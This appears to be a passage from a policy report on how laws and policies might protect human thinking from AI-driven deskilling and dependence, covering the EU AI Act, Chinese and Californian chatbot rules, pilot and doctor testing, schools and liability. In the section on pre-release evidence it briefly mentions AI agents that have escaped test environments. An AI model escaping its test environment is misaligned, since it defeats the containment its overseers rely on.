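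An earlier draft of the bill would have restricted rewards at unpredictable intervals, which slot machines use to keep people playing. Legislators removed that provision, so the final law relies mostly on notices. Notices may not achieve much, since Cheng and colleagues found that advice labelled as coming from an AI swayed people just as strongly. A lonely adult who talks to a companion for six hours a day also gets no reminder to take a break.

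China's approach is more interventionist. In December 2025 its internet regulator published draft rules for AI services that imitate a human personality and interact with users emotionally. Companies could not design these services to replace users' social lives, control users psychologically or get them addicted. They would have to assess how dependent each user was becoming and intervene in serious cases. They would also have to remind users to take a break after two hours of continuous use and make it easy to leave. If a user threatened suicide, an employee would have to take over the conversation. Chinese regulators often revise such drafts, so the final requirements may differ.

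China's draft rules directly address dependence in adults, which California's law hardly does. But they also reduce privacy, because a company can't assess a user's emotional state without monitoring what they say. In a country where the government has wide access to company data, some users may fear that monitoring more than the chatbot. Neither California's law nor the Chinese draft addresses whether people keep their skills.

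### Freedom of thought and rights over the mind

Human rights law offers broader protection, at least on paper. The Universal Declaration of Human Rights, the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights and the European Convention on Human Rights all protect freedom of thought. Governments may restrict how people express or act on their beliefs, for example to protect public order, but they may never interfere with what people think in private. In 2021 the UN's expert on freedom of religion or belief, Ahmed Shaheed, proposed that the right has four parts. People should be free to keep their thoughts to themselves, no one should punish them for their thoughts, no one should impermissibly alter those thoughts, and governments should create conditions in which people can think freely.

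The last two parts could apply to AI. A chatbot that secretly steered millions of people's opinions might impermissibly alter their thoughts, and a school system that never taught children to reason would not be creating the right conditions. But advertisers, priests and friends all try to change people's minds, and courts have decided too few cases on freedom of thought itself to establish where permissible influence ends.

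Mental integrity is a related right. The EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights protects everyone's "physical and mental integrity", and lawyers usually understand the mental part as protection from serious interference with the mind, such as forced psychiatric treatment. If Clark and Chalmers are right that a notebook can be part of someone's mind, a company that changed a heavily used AI assistant without warning might interfere with its users' mental integrity, though this would be an ambitious argument to make in court.

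Cognitive liberty is mostly an idea that scholars want the law to adopt. The legal scholar Nita Farahany describes it as a right to self-determination over one's brain and mental experiences, including the freedom to use or refuse technologies that change how one thinks. It would protect someone who lets Claude do all his thinking from a government that wanted to stop him. It would help him against the company that makes Claude only if he had not really chosen to rely on it that way.

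Lawmakers have used these ideas mainly to regulate devices that read or stimulate the brain. Chile amended its constitution in 2021 to protect brain activity and data from it. Two years later, its Supreme Court ordered the company Emotiv to delete a former senator's brain data. A law like Chile's would not normally cover a chatbot, which processes only what people type.

All these rights primarily bind governments. They apply to companies only when a government passes a law to enforce them, or when a court finds that it should have passed one. One such law is the ban on manipulation in Article 5 of the AI Act, which the Commission traces to the Charter's right to human dignity. The Commission says this right includes individual autonomy. The Council of Europe's 2024 convention on AI also asks governments to respect individual autonomy, although Britain has signed it but not ratified it. No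 binding right clearly protects someone who slowly loses the ability to think through a problem alone without having been manipulated.

### What each law covers

| Law | Loss of skill | Distorted belief | Dependence | Loss of control over decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 5 | No | If manipulation causes significant harm | If manipulation causes significant harm | If manipulation causes significant harm |
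| AI Act, Article 4 | No | Slightly, for staff who use AI | No | Slightly, for staff who use AI |
| AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 | Only if "competence" includes unaided skill | Partly, through awareness of automation bias | No | Yes, for high-risk systems from 2027 or 2028 |
| GDPR, Article 22 | No | No | No | Yes, for significant decisions made solely by machines |
| California's SB 243 | No | Only the belief that a chatbot is human | Partly, mainly for minors | No |
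| China's draft companion rules | No | Partly, by banning psychological control | Yes | No |
| Freedom of thought and mental integrity | Unclear | In principle, but largely untested | Unclear | No |

Some laws already require people to keep up a skill. Under US aviation rules, pilots generally may not carry passengers unless they have personally handled the controls for at least three take-offs and landings in the previous 90 days. The rule protects passengers, and it works because regulators can count landings and agree on what a pilot must be able to do. A medical regulator could similarly count the scans a doctor reads unaided, but an equivalent rule for planning one's own week is harder to imagine.

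## Policies proposed to preserve human judgement

Few governments have tried policies to preserve human judgement as AI spreads. Aviation has the most experience with the problem, because its regulators have worried for more than a decade about pilots who rarely fly by hand.

### Keeping pilots in practice

The rule on take-offs and landings guarantees only a few minutes of hand-flying, so regulators also advise airlines on preserving the skill. *Manual Flight Operations* (2013), an alert from the US Federal Aviation Administration, reported an increase in manual handling errors. It warned that constant use of the autopilot could make pilots less able to recover quickly when an aircraft gets into trouble, and encouraged airlines to let pilots fly by hand when the workload is low.

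The FAA's *Flightpath Management* (2022) says each pilot should be "fully capable of manually flying the aircraft", and that airlines should identify suitable opportunities for practice on ordinary flights. This guidance isn't law, though it points out that US regulations already require airlines to train pilots in manual flying.

European regulators are more cautious. *Manual Flight Training and Operations* (2025), a bulletin from the EU's aviation safety agency (EASA), encourages airlines to include manual flying in training and, when feasible, on ordinary flights. But the advice is voluntary, and EASA does not think the problem justifies a binding directive. Some European airlines require full automation except during take-off and landing, while others encourage pilots to switch it off whenever they can below a certain height. EASA is also wary of the extensive manual flying that the American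 guidance allows on commercial flights. It wants airlines to choose the conditions carefully and check flight data for any loss of precision. The invented clinic faced the same trade-off, since practising on real patients is also risky. Simulators avoid this trade-off, because an examiner can make the autopilot fail without endangering anyone.

The evidence behind this advice is reasonable but limited. *Manual Flight Operations*, a RASG-PA safety advisory for the Americas, reports an industry survey of 5,650 respondents which found that pilots can lose manual skills without regular practice, but a survey mainly records what people believe. A NASA study put 16 airline pilots in a simulator and gradually reduced the automation. Their handling of the controls held up fairly well, but they had more trouble keeping track of their position and recognising faults. ACT ARC, a committee that advises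 the FAA on training, cites the study's conclusion that such cognitive skills erode quickly without practice. Hand-flying in clear weather may therefore exercise the wrong skill, as pilots also need practice at working out what has gone wrong.

### Testing doctors and lawyers without AI

Regulators could adapt two existing medical schemes to guard against deskilling by AI, although neither was created for that purpose. US law requires doctors who interpret mammograms, which are X-rays of the breast, to have read at least 960 in the previous two years. Mammograms count even if software marked the tumour first. Regulators could instead count only those that a doctor reads before seeing the software's answer. In Britain's breast screening programme, readers regularly assess themselves on difficult past cases with known outcomes, under a scheme called PERFORMS. Regulators could keep AI out of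 these tests.

At the invented clinic, each doctor would take two tests a year, each with 60 old scans. At five minutes a scan, that would take about ten hours a year. If half the scans show cancer, a doctor who can still find 85% of cancers would find 25 or 26 of the 30 in one test, and a doctor who has slipped to 70% would find about 21. Luck could easily shift either score by two or three, so one bad result should lead to another test, not a suspension. Over two years, the two doctors would be expected to find 102 and 84 of 120 cancers, a gap that luck is unlikely to explain.

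Such tests can miss lapses in attention, because people tend to concentrate when they know somebody is testing them. The Polish endoscopists may have found fewer growths because they paid less attention on days without AI. To detect this, a hospital would also have to check results from ordinary days when the tool is off.

The case for testing lawyers is weaker than the case for testing pilots, because a lawyer's client can usually wait a day if her AI system fails, while a pilot may have only seconds to act. Aspiring lawyers usually sit supervised exams before they qualify. After that, most US states require them to attend a set number of hours of courses, which they can do without drafting anything. A professional body could add a supervised drafting exercise every few years. The case for testing judges is stronger, if they must understand an analysis well enough to adopt or reject it.

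### Rules that employers write for themselves

Some employers may act before regulators do. GPAI Policy Lab's *Protecting Cognitive Integrity* sets rules for staff at a group that works on AI policy. Staff should not use AI as the first step in reasoning or analysis. For example, someone writing a report should work out the plan and arguments alone, then use AI to test and rephrase them. Mechanical tasks such as translation and formatting are exempt. Staff should also avoid long stretches of reflection without talking to anyone, and watch for warning signs in themselves and their colleagues. David, who wrote the policy, reports never having seen another document like it.

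The policy costs almost nothing to introduce. It has some support from the experiment with meals, in which people who had to decide first or wait for advice copied fewer of the AI's mistakes. Whether it preserves skill over several years is unknown. Its success also depends on people following it when a deadline is close and nobody is watching.

Practice can take up much more of a commercial firm's time. The trainee at the hypothetical law firm takes four hours to draft a contract by hand and one hour with AI. If she drafts one contract in five by hand, she finishes 25 in a 40-hour week instead of 40. The partner also has to correct her drafts. If she leaves after two years, another firm gets most of the benefit of her practice.

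Voluntary policies will therefore produce too little training wherever staff often change firms. A professional regulator could solve this by requiring every trainee to submit drafts written without AI before qualifying. All firms would then bear the cost of training, and none would lose business to a rival that skipped it. The requirement would need regular review, because a drafting skill that matters now may be useless in ten years.

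Other employers could start by finding out how dependent they have become on AI. The World Economic Forum's *As AI becomes cognitive infrastructure, policy-makers must govern for resilience* (2026) argues that governments should treat AI as infrastructure for thinking, not merely as software. One way to apply this is a yearly drill in which an office works for a day without AI to learn which tasks its staff can no longer do, much as hospitals test their emergency generators before they need them.

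### What schools can require

Schools have the clearest authority to protect skills, because their purpose is to teach them. Their simplest tool is the supervised exam. In England's GCSE mathematics course, which most pupils finish at 16, pupils may not use a calculator in one of the three exam papers. An education ministry could likewise allow AI for some work and ban it for the rest.

The weight given to a supervised exam can determine whether pupils get a higher final mark by having AI do their homework. Suppose one pupil has AI do her homework and scores 95 on it but 50 in the exam, while another does his own and scores 75 on it and 65 in the exam. She beats him by 77 to 71 if the exam is worth 40% of the final mark, but he wins by 67 to 59 if it is worth 80%. With these scores, the pupil who does his own homework gets the higher mark only if the exam counts for more than about 57%.

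Giving exams more weight favours pupils who work well under time pressure, and exams can't assess a project that takes a month. Some disabled pupils also need software in exams that others should not have. A short conversation in which the pupil explains and defends a project would help teachers assess longer work, though it takes far more of their time than marking an essay.

China's government has also restricted pupils' use of AI. In May 2025 its education ministry told schools that primary pupils must not use open-ended AI content generation on their own, although teachers may use it in class. The rule directly targets the failure to acquire skills, but it is hard to enforce at home, and the Turkish school trial suggests that the type of help matters more than whether a pupil gets any.

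Brookings' *Is it time to measure cognitive stunting?* (2026) proposes to start by measuring "cognitive stunting", the failure of a child's thinking to develop because AI has replaced too much of the effort that development requires. The paper compares this to physical stunting, which doctors detect by checking children's height against the norm for their age. A low result isn't a diagnosis, but it gives doctors a reason to look further. Brookings wants the US Congress to investigate whether a similar check is feasible for thinking. This might use the NIH Toolbox, a set of tests with norms for people from age seven, or add questions to an existing study that follows more than 10,000 adolescents.

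Critical thinking is much harder to measure than height. A low score could also have many causes, including poor sleep, illness or bad teaching. Brookings acknowledges that researchers would have to separate the effects of AI from those of other influences, such as social media. They would need to record how children use AI as well as how they score. Tracking should probably begin with anonymous samples, since labelling a particular child "stunted" could do harm before anyone knew what the label meant. National tests that pupils take without AI could provide some of the data at little extra cost.

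### Age limits and rules against dependence

An age limit is a less targeted measure. Since December 2025, Australia has required social media platforms to take reasonable steps to stop children under 16 from having accounts. A similar limit on companion chatbots could reduce emotional dependence, and excluded children would lose little that helps them learn. A limit on all chatbots would be much harder to justify, because it would also take away tutors that give hints. The Centre for Future Generations' *Why we turn to AI systems* notes that a European Commission panel on child safety recommended in 2026 helping children learn to use these technologies instead of relying on access restrictions alone.

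Age limits also do nothing for adults, but the EU's planned Digital Fairness Act, a consumer protection law, might help them. The European Policy Centre's *Who profits when AI earns your trust?* argues that the Act should address chatbots funded by advertising. The makers of these chatbots earn more when users stay longer and reveal more, so they have reason to design chatbots that encourage attachment and agree with whatever users say. The evidence that people prefer flattering advice makes this a reasonable fear. But a ban on advertising could mean that people like Farida, who needed help with her landlord, have to pay for a subscription. Limits on using intimate conversations to target adverts would remove some of the incentive with less risk of that.

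The Centre for Future Generations wants the same law to treat vulnerability as a matter of degree that applies to everyone, rather than a fixed status of certain groups. The law would then cover an adult who becomes dependent on a chatbot after a divorce. This approach could also weaken protection if regulators stopped distinguishing between mild and severe cases, or justify interfering with any adult on the grounds that everyone is vulnerable. The law would still need to give priority to the people at greatest risk.

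### Testing products for their effects on thinking

The Centre's wider programme is the most developed attempt to make human thinking a subject of AI regulation. Its goal is "cognitive integrity", the capacity to think and decide for oneself without systems steering or degrading that ability. The Centre wants regulators to use this as a common standard when they enforce existing EU laws, and AI developers to evaluate how their systems affect people's thinking and behaviour, as well as society over time. *Collective societal risks*, a study from Sweden's trade agency, Kommerskollegium, also warns about effects that build up slowly across a population.

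A regulator could require such evaluations before release. The developer of a tutoring chatbot, for example, might recruit 800 students, give the chatbot to a randomly chosen half for eight weeks, and then test all of them without AI. A trial of this size would have a good chance of detecting an effect about a quarter as large as the one Shen and Tamkin estimated for programmers. At £500 a student, it would cost £400,000.

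An eight-week trial is too short to reveal a decline that takes years, and students in the comparison group might use another chatbot. One participant in the forum discussion *Cognitive security as an AI safety cause area* suggests simulating people's responses by computer, then recruiting many real people to check the simulations and measure long-term effects. Another doubts that either step is feasible. Simulated students are a particularly poor substitute here because their programmers have to assume how much people learn from practice, which is what the trial is meant to find out.

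Developers could test a design, such as giving hints before answers, instead of repeating the trial for every model. They would then only need to check quickly that each new model follows the design.

Governments may also lack the legal power to require any of this. The House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) lists pre-release safety evidence among ten gaps for Britain to address. The report covers AI safety and security in general, including agents that have escaped test environments. If Parliament creates a duty to provide such evidence, regulators could later extend it to cover how products sold to schools affect learning.

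### Opening company data to researchers

Average results can hide serious harm to a minority. Suppose 5% of a chatbot's users lose 19 points on a reasoning test and the other 95% gain one point. The average doesn't change, but if the chatbot has 100 million users, five million of them have become much worse at reasoning. To find them, researchers need to know who uses the product, how, and for how long.

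The Centre for Future Generations' *How the effects of AI systems compound in people and society* argues that social media companies hold data that would resolve much of the uncertainty about social media, but keep it to themselves and then tell courts that the published evidence is inconclusive. The EU's Digital Services Act gives approved researchers access to data from very large platforms, though the Centre says progress has been slow and contested. The Act also requires independent audits, but auditors check how a company assessed its risks instead of assessing the risks directly. The Centre wants AI rules to require data access for researchers from the start.

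CETEP's *Democracy in AI Mediated Environments* (2026), a European policy brief, also calls for better access and independent audits. It focuses more on distorted beliefs, and proposes broadening the legal definition of manipulation to cover influence by generative AI.

The Centre describes the lack of proof as "a measurement problem, not an evidence gap". That may be true of social media and compulsive use, but not of skill. A company's records show what a student typed but not what she could have written alone, so even complete access to them would not answer the main question. Researchers would need to combine the records with tests. They could recruit several thousand volunteers willing to share their chat histories and take a test without AI every six months.

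Chat histories are often more intimate than medical records, so a leak could do great damage. Researchers should analyse them on a secure system and publish only group results. Many studies would need only to record how long a person used a chatbot and whether that person asked for answers or explanations. Companies would have to pay for the system, but they could keep selling their products during the research.

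### Claims that rely on population evidence

The Centre's boldest proposal would let groups claim compensation when no individual member can prove what caused their loss. The group could instead rely on evidence that a design feature harms people across a population.

Suppose 100,000 students use a homework chatbot that gives answers immediately, and 30% of them (30,000) later fail a writing test taken without AI. A large trial randomly assigned similar students to either this version or one that gives hints, and only 20% of those given hints failed. A consumer group sues the developer, arguing that about 20,000 students would have failed anyway, so the design caused the other 10,000 failures.

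Each of the 30,000 students who failed would probably lose an individual case. The chance that the design caused any one failure is 10,000 in 30,000, or a third, and civil courts usually require a claimant to show that her version is more likely than not. If *R* is the risk with the feature divided by the risk without it, the share of failures due to the feature is:

(R − 1) / R

Here *R* is 30 divided by 20, or 1.5, so the share is one third. The share exceeds one half only when *R* is greater than 2. A developer could therefore harm thousands of people and owe nothing if its product less than doubled the risk.

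A collective claim would avoid this problem by calculating the total loss. If a writing course costs €600 and the chatbot harmed 10,000 students, the developer would owe €6 million. A court could divide this among everyone who failed, at €200 each, but two-thirds of the money would then go to students the chatbot had not harmed. It might be better for the court to use the money to fund 10,000 free places on the course.

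The developer would first attack the comparison. Random assignment would prevent it from arguing that weaker students had chosen the version that gave quick answers, but it could still say that many students also used other chatbots. California's Supreme Court dealt with a similar problem in *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980), which involved women who had developed cancer after their mothers took the drug DES during pregnancy. The women could not identify which company had made the pills, so the court allowed damages in proportion to each maker's share of the market. The Centre's proposal goes considerably further, because the dispute in *Sindell* was about who had made the drug, while nobody can tell which students the homework chatbot harmed.

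The Centre also suggests a standard of proof that would require claimants to show that a feature acts on a known pathway to harm, rather than that it caused a particular condition. This standard is sensible for deciding what a regulator should investigate, but it would be too easy to meet in claims for damages. Any labour-saving product reduces practice, and less practice tends to reduce skill, so a claim against a calculator would also meet the standard. Claimants seeking damages should still have to show how much harm occurred.

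Real effects may also be smaller than in this example. In the online mathematics records, the estimated fall would raise a typical student's failure rate on supervised word problems from about 40% to 47%. Even if AI caused the entire increase, it would account for only about 15% of the failures, and no single company would be responsible for all of that 15%.

Claims about dependence are likely to succeed sooner than claims about lost skills. The Centre notes that in March 2026 a US jury found Meta and YouTube negligent over addictive design, although appeals are pending. The EU's new product liability rules, due to apply to products sold after 9 December 2026, treat software as a product and cover medically recognised psychological harm. Failing a writing test is not a medical condition, so lawmakers would have to decide that losing a skill, or never acquiring it, deserves compensation before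 the students could use their statistics to support a claim.

Liability could also discourage research. A developer that tests its own product may produce the evidence that plaintiffs need, so a cautious lawyer would advise it not to run the tests. Governments could reduce this problem by requiring the research, or by limiting damages for companies that publish their results and fix the faults they find.

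### Official advice and public information

On 16 November 2026, the European Commission's Group of Chief Scientific Advisors and another of its advisory bodies, the European Group on Ethics in Science and New Technologies, issued a joint statement titled *The next phase of artificial intelligence*. They consider traditional safeguards inadequate for AI. They want the EU to enforce its existing laws without weakening them, evaluate AI systems independently of the companies that make them, and learn from failures and near misses. Low-risk uses could move ahead quickly, but systems that are high-risk, highly autonomous or difficult to reverse would need stronger testing and human oversight.

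The statement's full title includes "human agency", but its abstract proposes no separate measures to preserve people's skills. DG Humana's *When advisers say AI must protect human agency* (2026) asks whose agency such statements refer to. In its example, a clerk has 40 minutes to check a computer's ranking of 200 applicants for housing, or 12 seconds for each. She formally has agency because she can change the order, but the applicants have no way to reach her.

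The advisers' idea of reversibility can help decide which skills to protect. A pupil who leaves school unable to write has lost years that are hard to replace, while an experienced doctor whose skills have faded may recover them with a few weeks of practice. By this standard, children's use of AI for learning deserves more caution than most adult uses, even though nobody gets hurt when a homework chatbot makes a mistake.

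In *Brainrot*, Chalkidis and Søgaard argue that governments need to regulate AI companies, as they have regulated earlier technologies and industries, because commercial incentives work against protecting users' thinking. They also want public information campaigns to counter the excitement about AI, which they attribute mostly to the industry itself. The campaigns would warn people about relying on AI too much, sharing private information with it and using it for legal or medical advice.

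Information campaigns are cheap and leave adults free to choose. The two researchers' reasoning implies that such campaigns will do little for people who are already addicted. They are more promising for students who don't realise that easy practice can leave them knowing less. A campaign could describe to them the Turkish pupils who did better in practice with a chatbot and then worse on the test. It should not claim that ChatGPT damages people's brains, because the study behind that claim is too weak.

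### What regulation costs small firms and patients

Compulsory trials could strengthen the largest companies. A £400,000 trial would cost a developer with 100 million users less than half a penny per user, but a start-up with 10,000 users would pay £40 per user. The Centre for Future Generations blames concentrated ownership for some of the harm to people's thinking, so its demand for safety evaluations could work against its aims.

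Governments could limit this effect by requiring expensive trials only from the biggest developers, as the Digital Services Act reserves its strictest duties for platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Small firms could use designs that had already passed, or join a publicly funded trial. But even an app with 50,000 users can make lonely people dependent on it, so basic rules against exploiting them should apply to companies of every size.

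Delay can be a bigger drawback than the work of running a trial. The invented clinic's tool finds ten extra cancers a year. If a regulator kept it out of 200 such clinics for six months while researchers studied its effect on doctors' skill, the doctors would miss about 1,000 cancers that the tool would have caught. Testing the doctors before the tool arrives and continuing to test them afterwards would be far better. Delaying a new homework chatbot for three months would do less harm, because pupils would still have their teachers and textbooks.

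### What to do now and what to postpone

Mandates, liability, defaults and information suit different problems, partly because they leave people with different amounts of choice.

| Instrument | Best use | Main weakness | When to use it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mandate | Unaided tests for pilots and doctors; supervised exams | May preserve a skill that people no longer need | Now, where others rely on the skill |
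| Liability | Designs that make people ill or dependent | Discourages companies from studying their own products | Now for illness; later for lost skill |
| Default | Tutoring products that give hints first | Users can switch it off or go elsewhere | Now, in products that schools buy |
| Information | Adults deciding how to use AI for themselves | Easy to ignore | Now, if the claims have good evidence |

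Some of these policies would be worth having even if AI did little damage to people's skills. Tests on old scans identify people who read scans poorly, whatever the cause, and supervised exams make a certificate more trustworthy. Defaults are easy to reverse, and a ministry can introduce them without a new law by buying only tutoring software that gives hints first and lets teachers change the setting.

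Measuring people's abilities before a new tool arrives is the most urgent step. A hospital can wait until 2029 to decide about compulsory practice, but it can't find out then how well its doctors read scans in 2026. Schools that are about to give every pupil an AI tutor face the same problem. Access to company data is nearly as urgent, because developers may delete old records and withdraw old models.

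Other policies should wait. Nobody yet knows how to test reliably, before release, how a general-purpose chatbot will affect adults' thinking over several years, so requiring such a test for approval would cause real delays and provide little protection. Awarding damages for lost skill would require better estimates of the harm and a decision about whether the law should recognise it. Compulsory time limits would restrict adults who benefit from AI as well as those who don't, and the damage to skill seems to depend more on how people use AI than on how long they use it.

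Governments could say in advance what evidence would lead them to change these policies. If the proposed trial in 20 hospitals found a loss of skill that remained after three months without the tool, medical regulators would have good reason to require regular practice as well as testing. If the loss disappeared within weeks, a short refresher course before each planned shutdown of the tool might be enough. If students randomly assigned an AI that gives answers still did worse a year after their course ended, education ministries could extend the hints-first default from software that schools buy to any product sold for children's homework.
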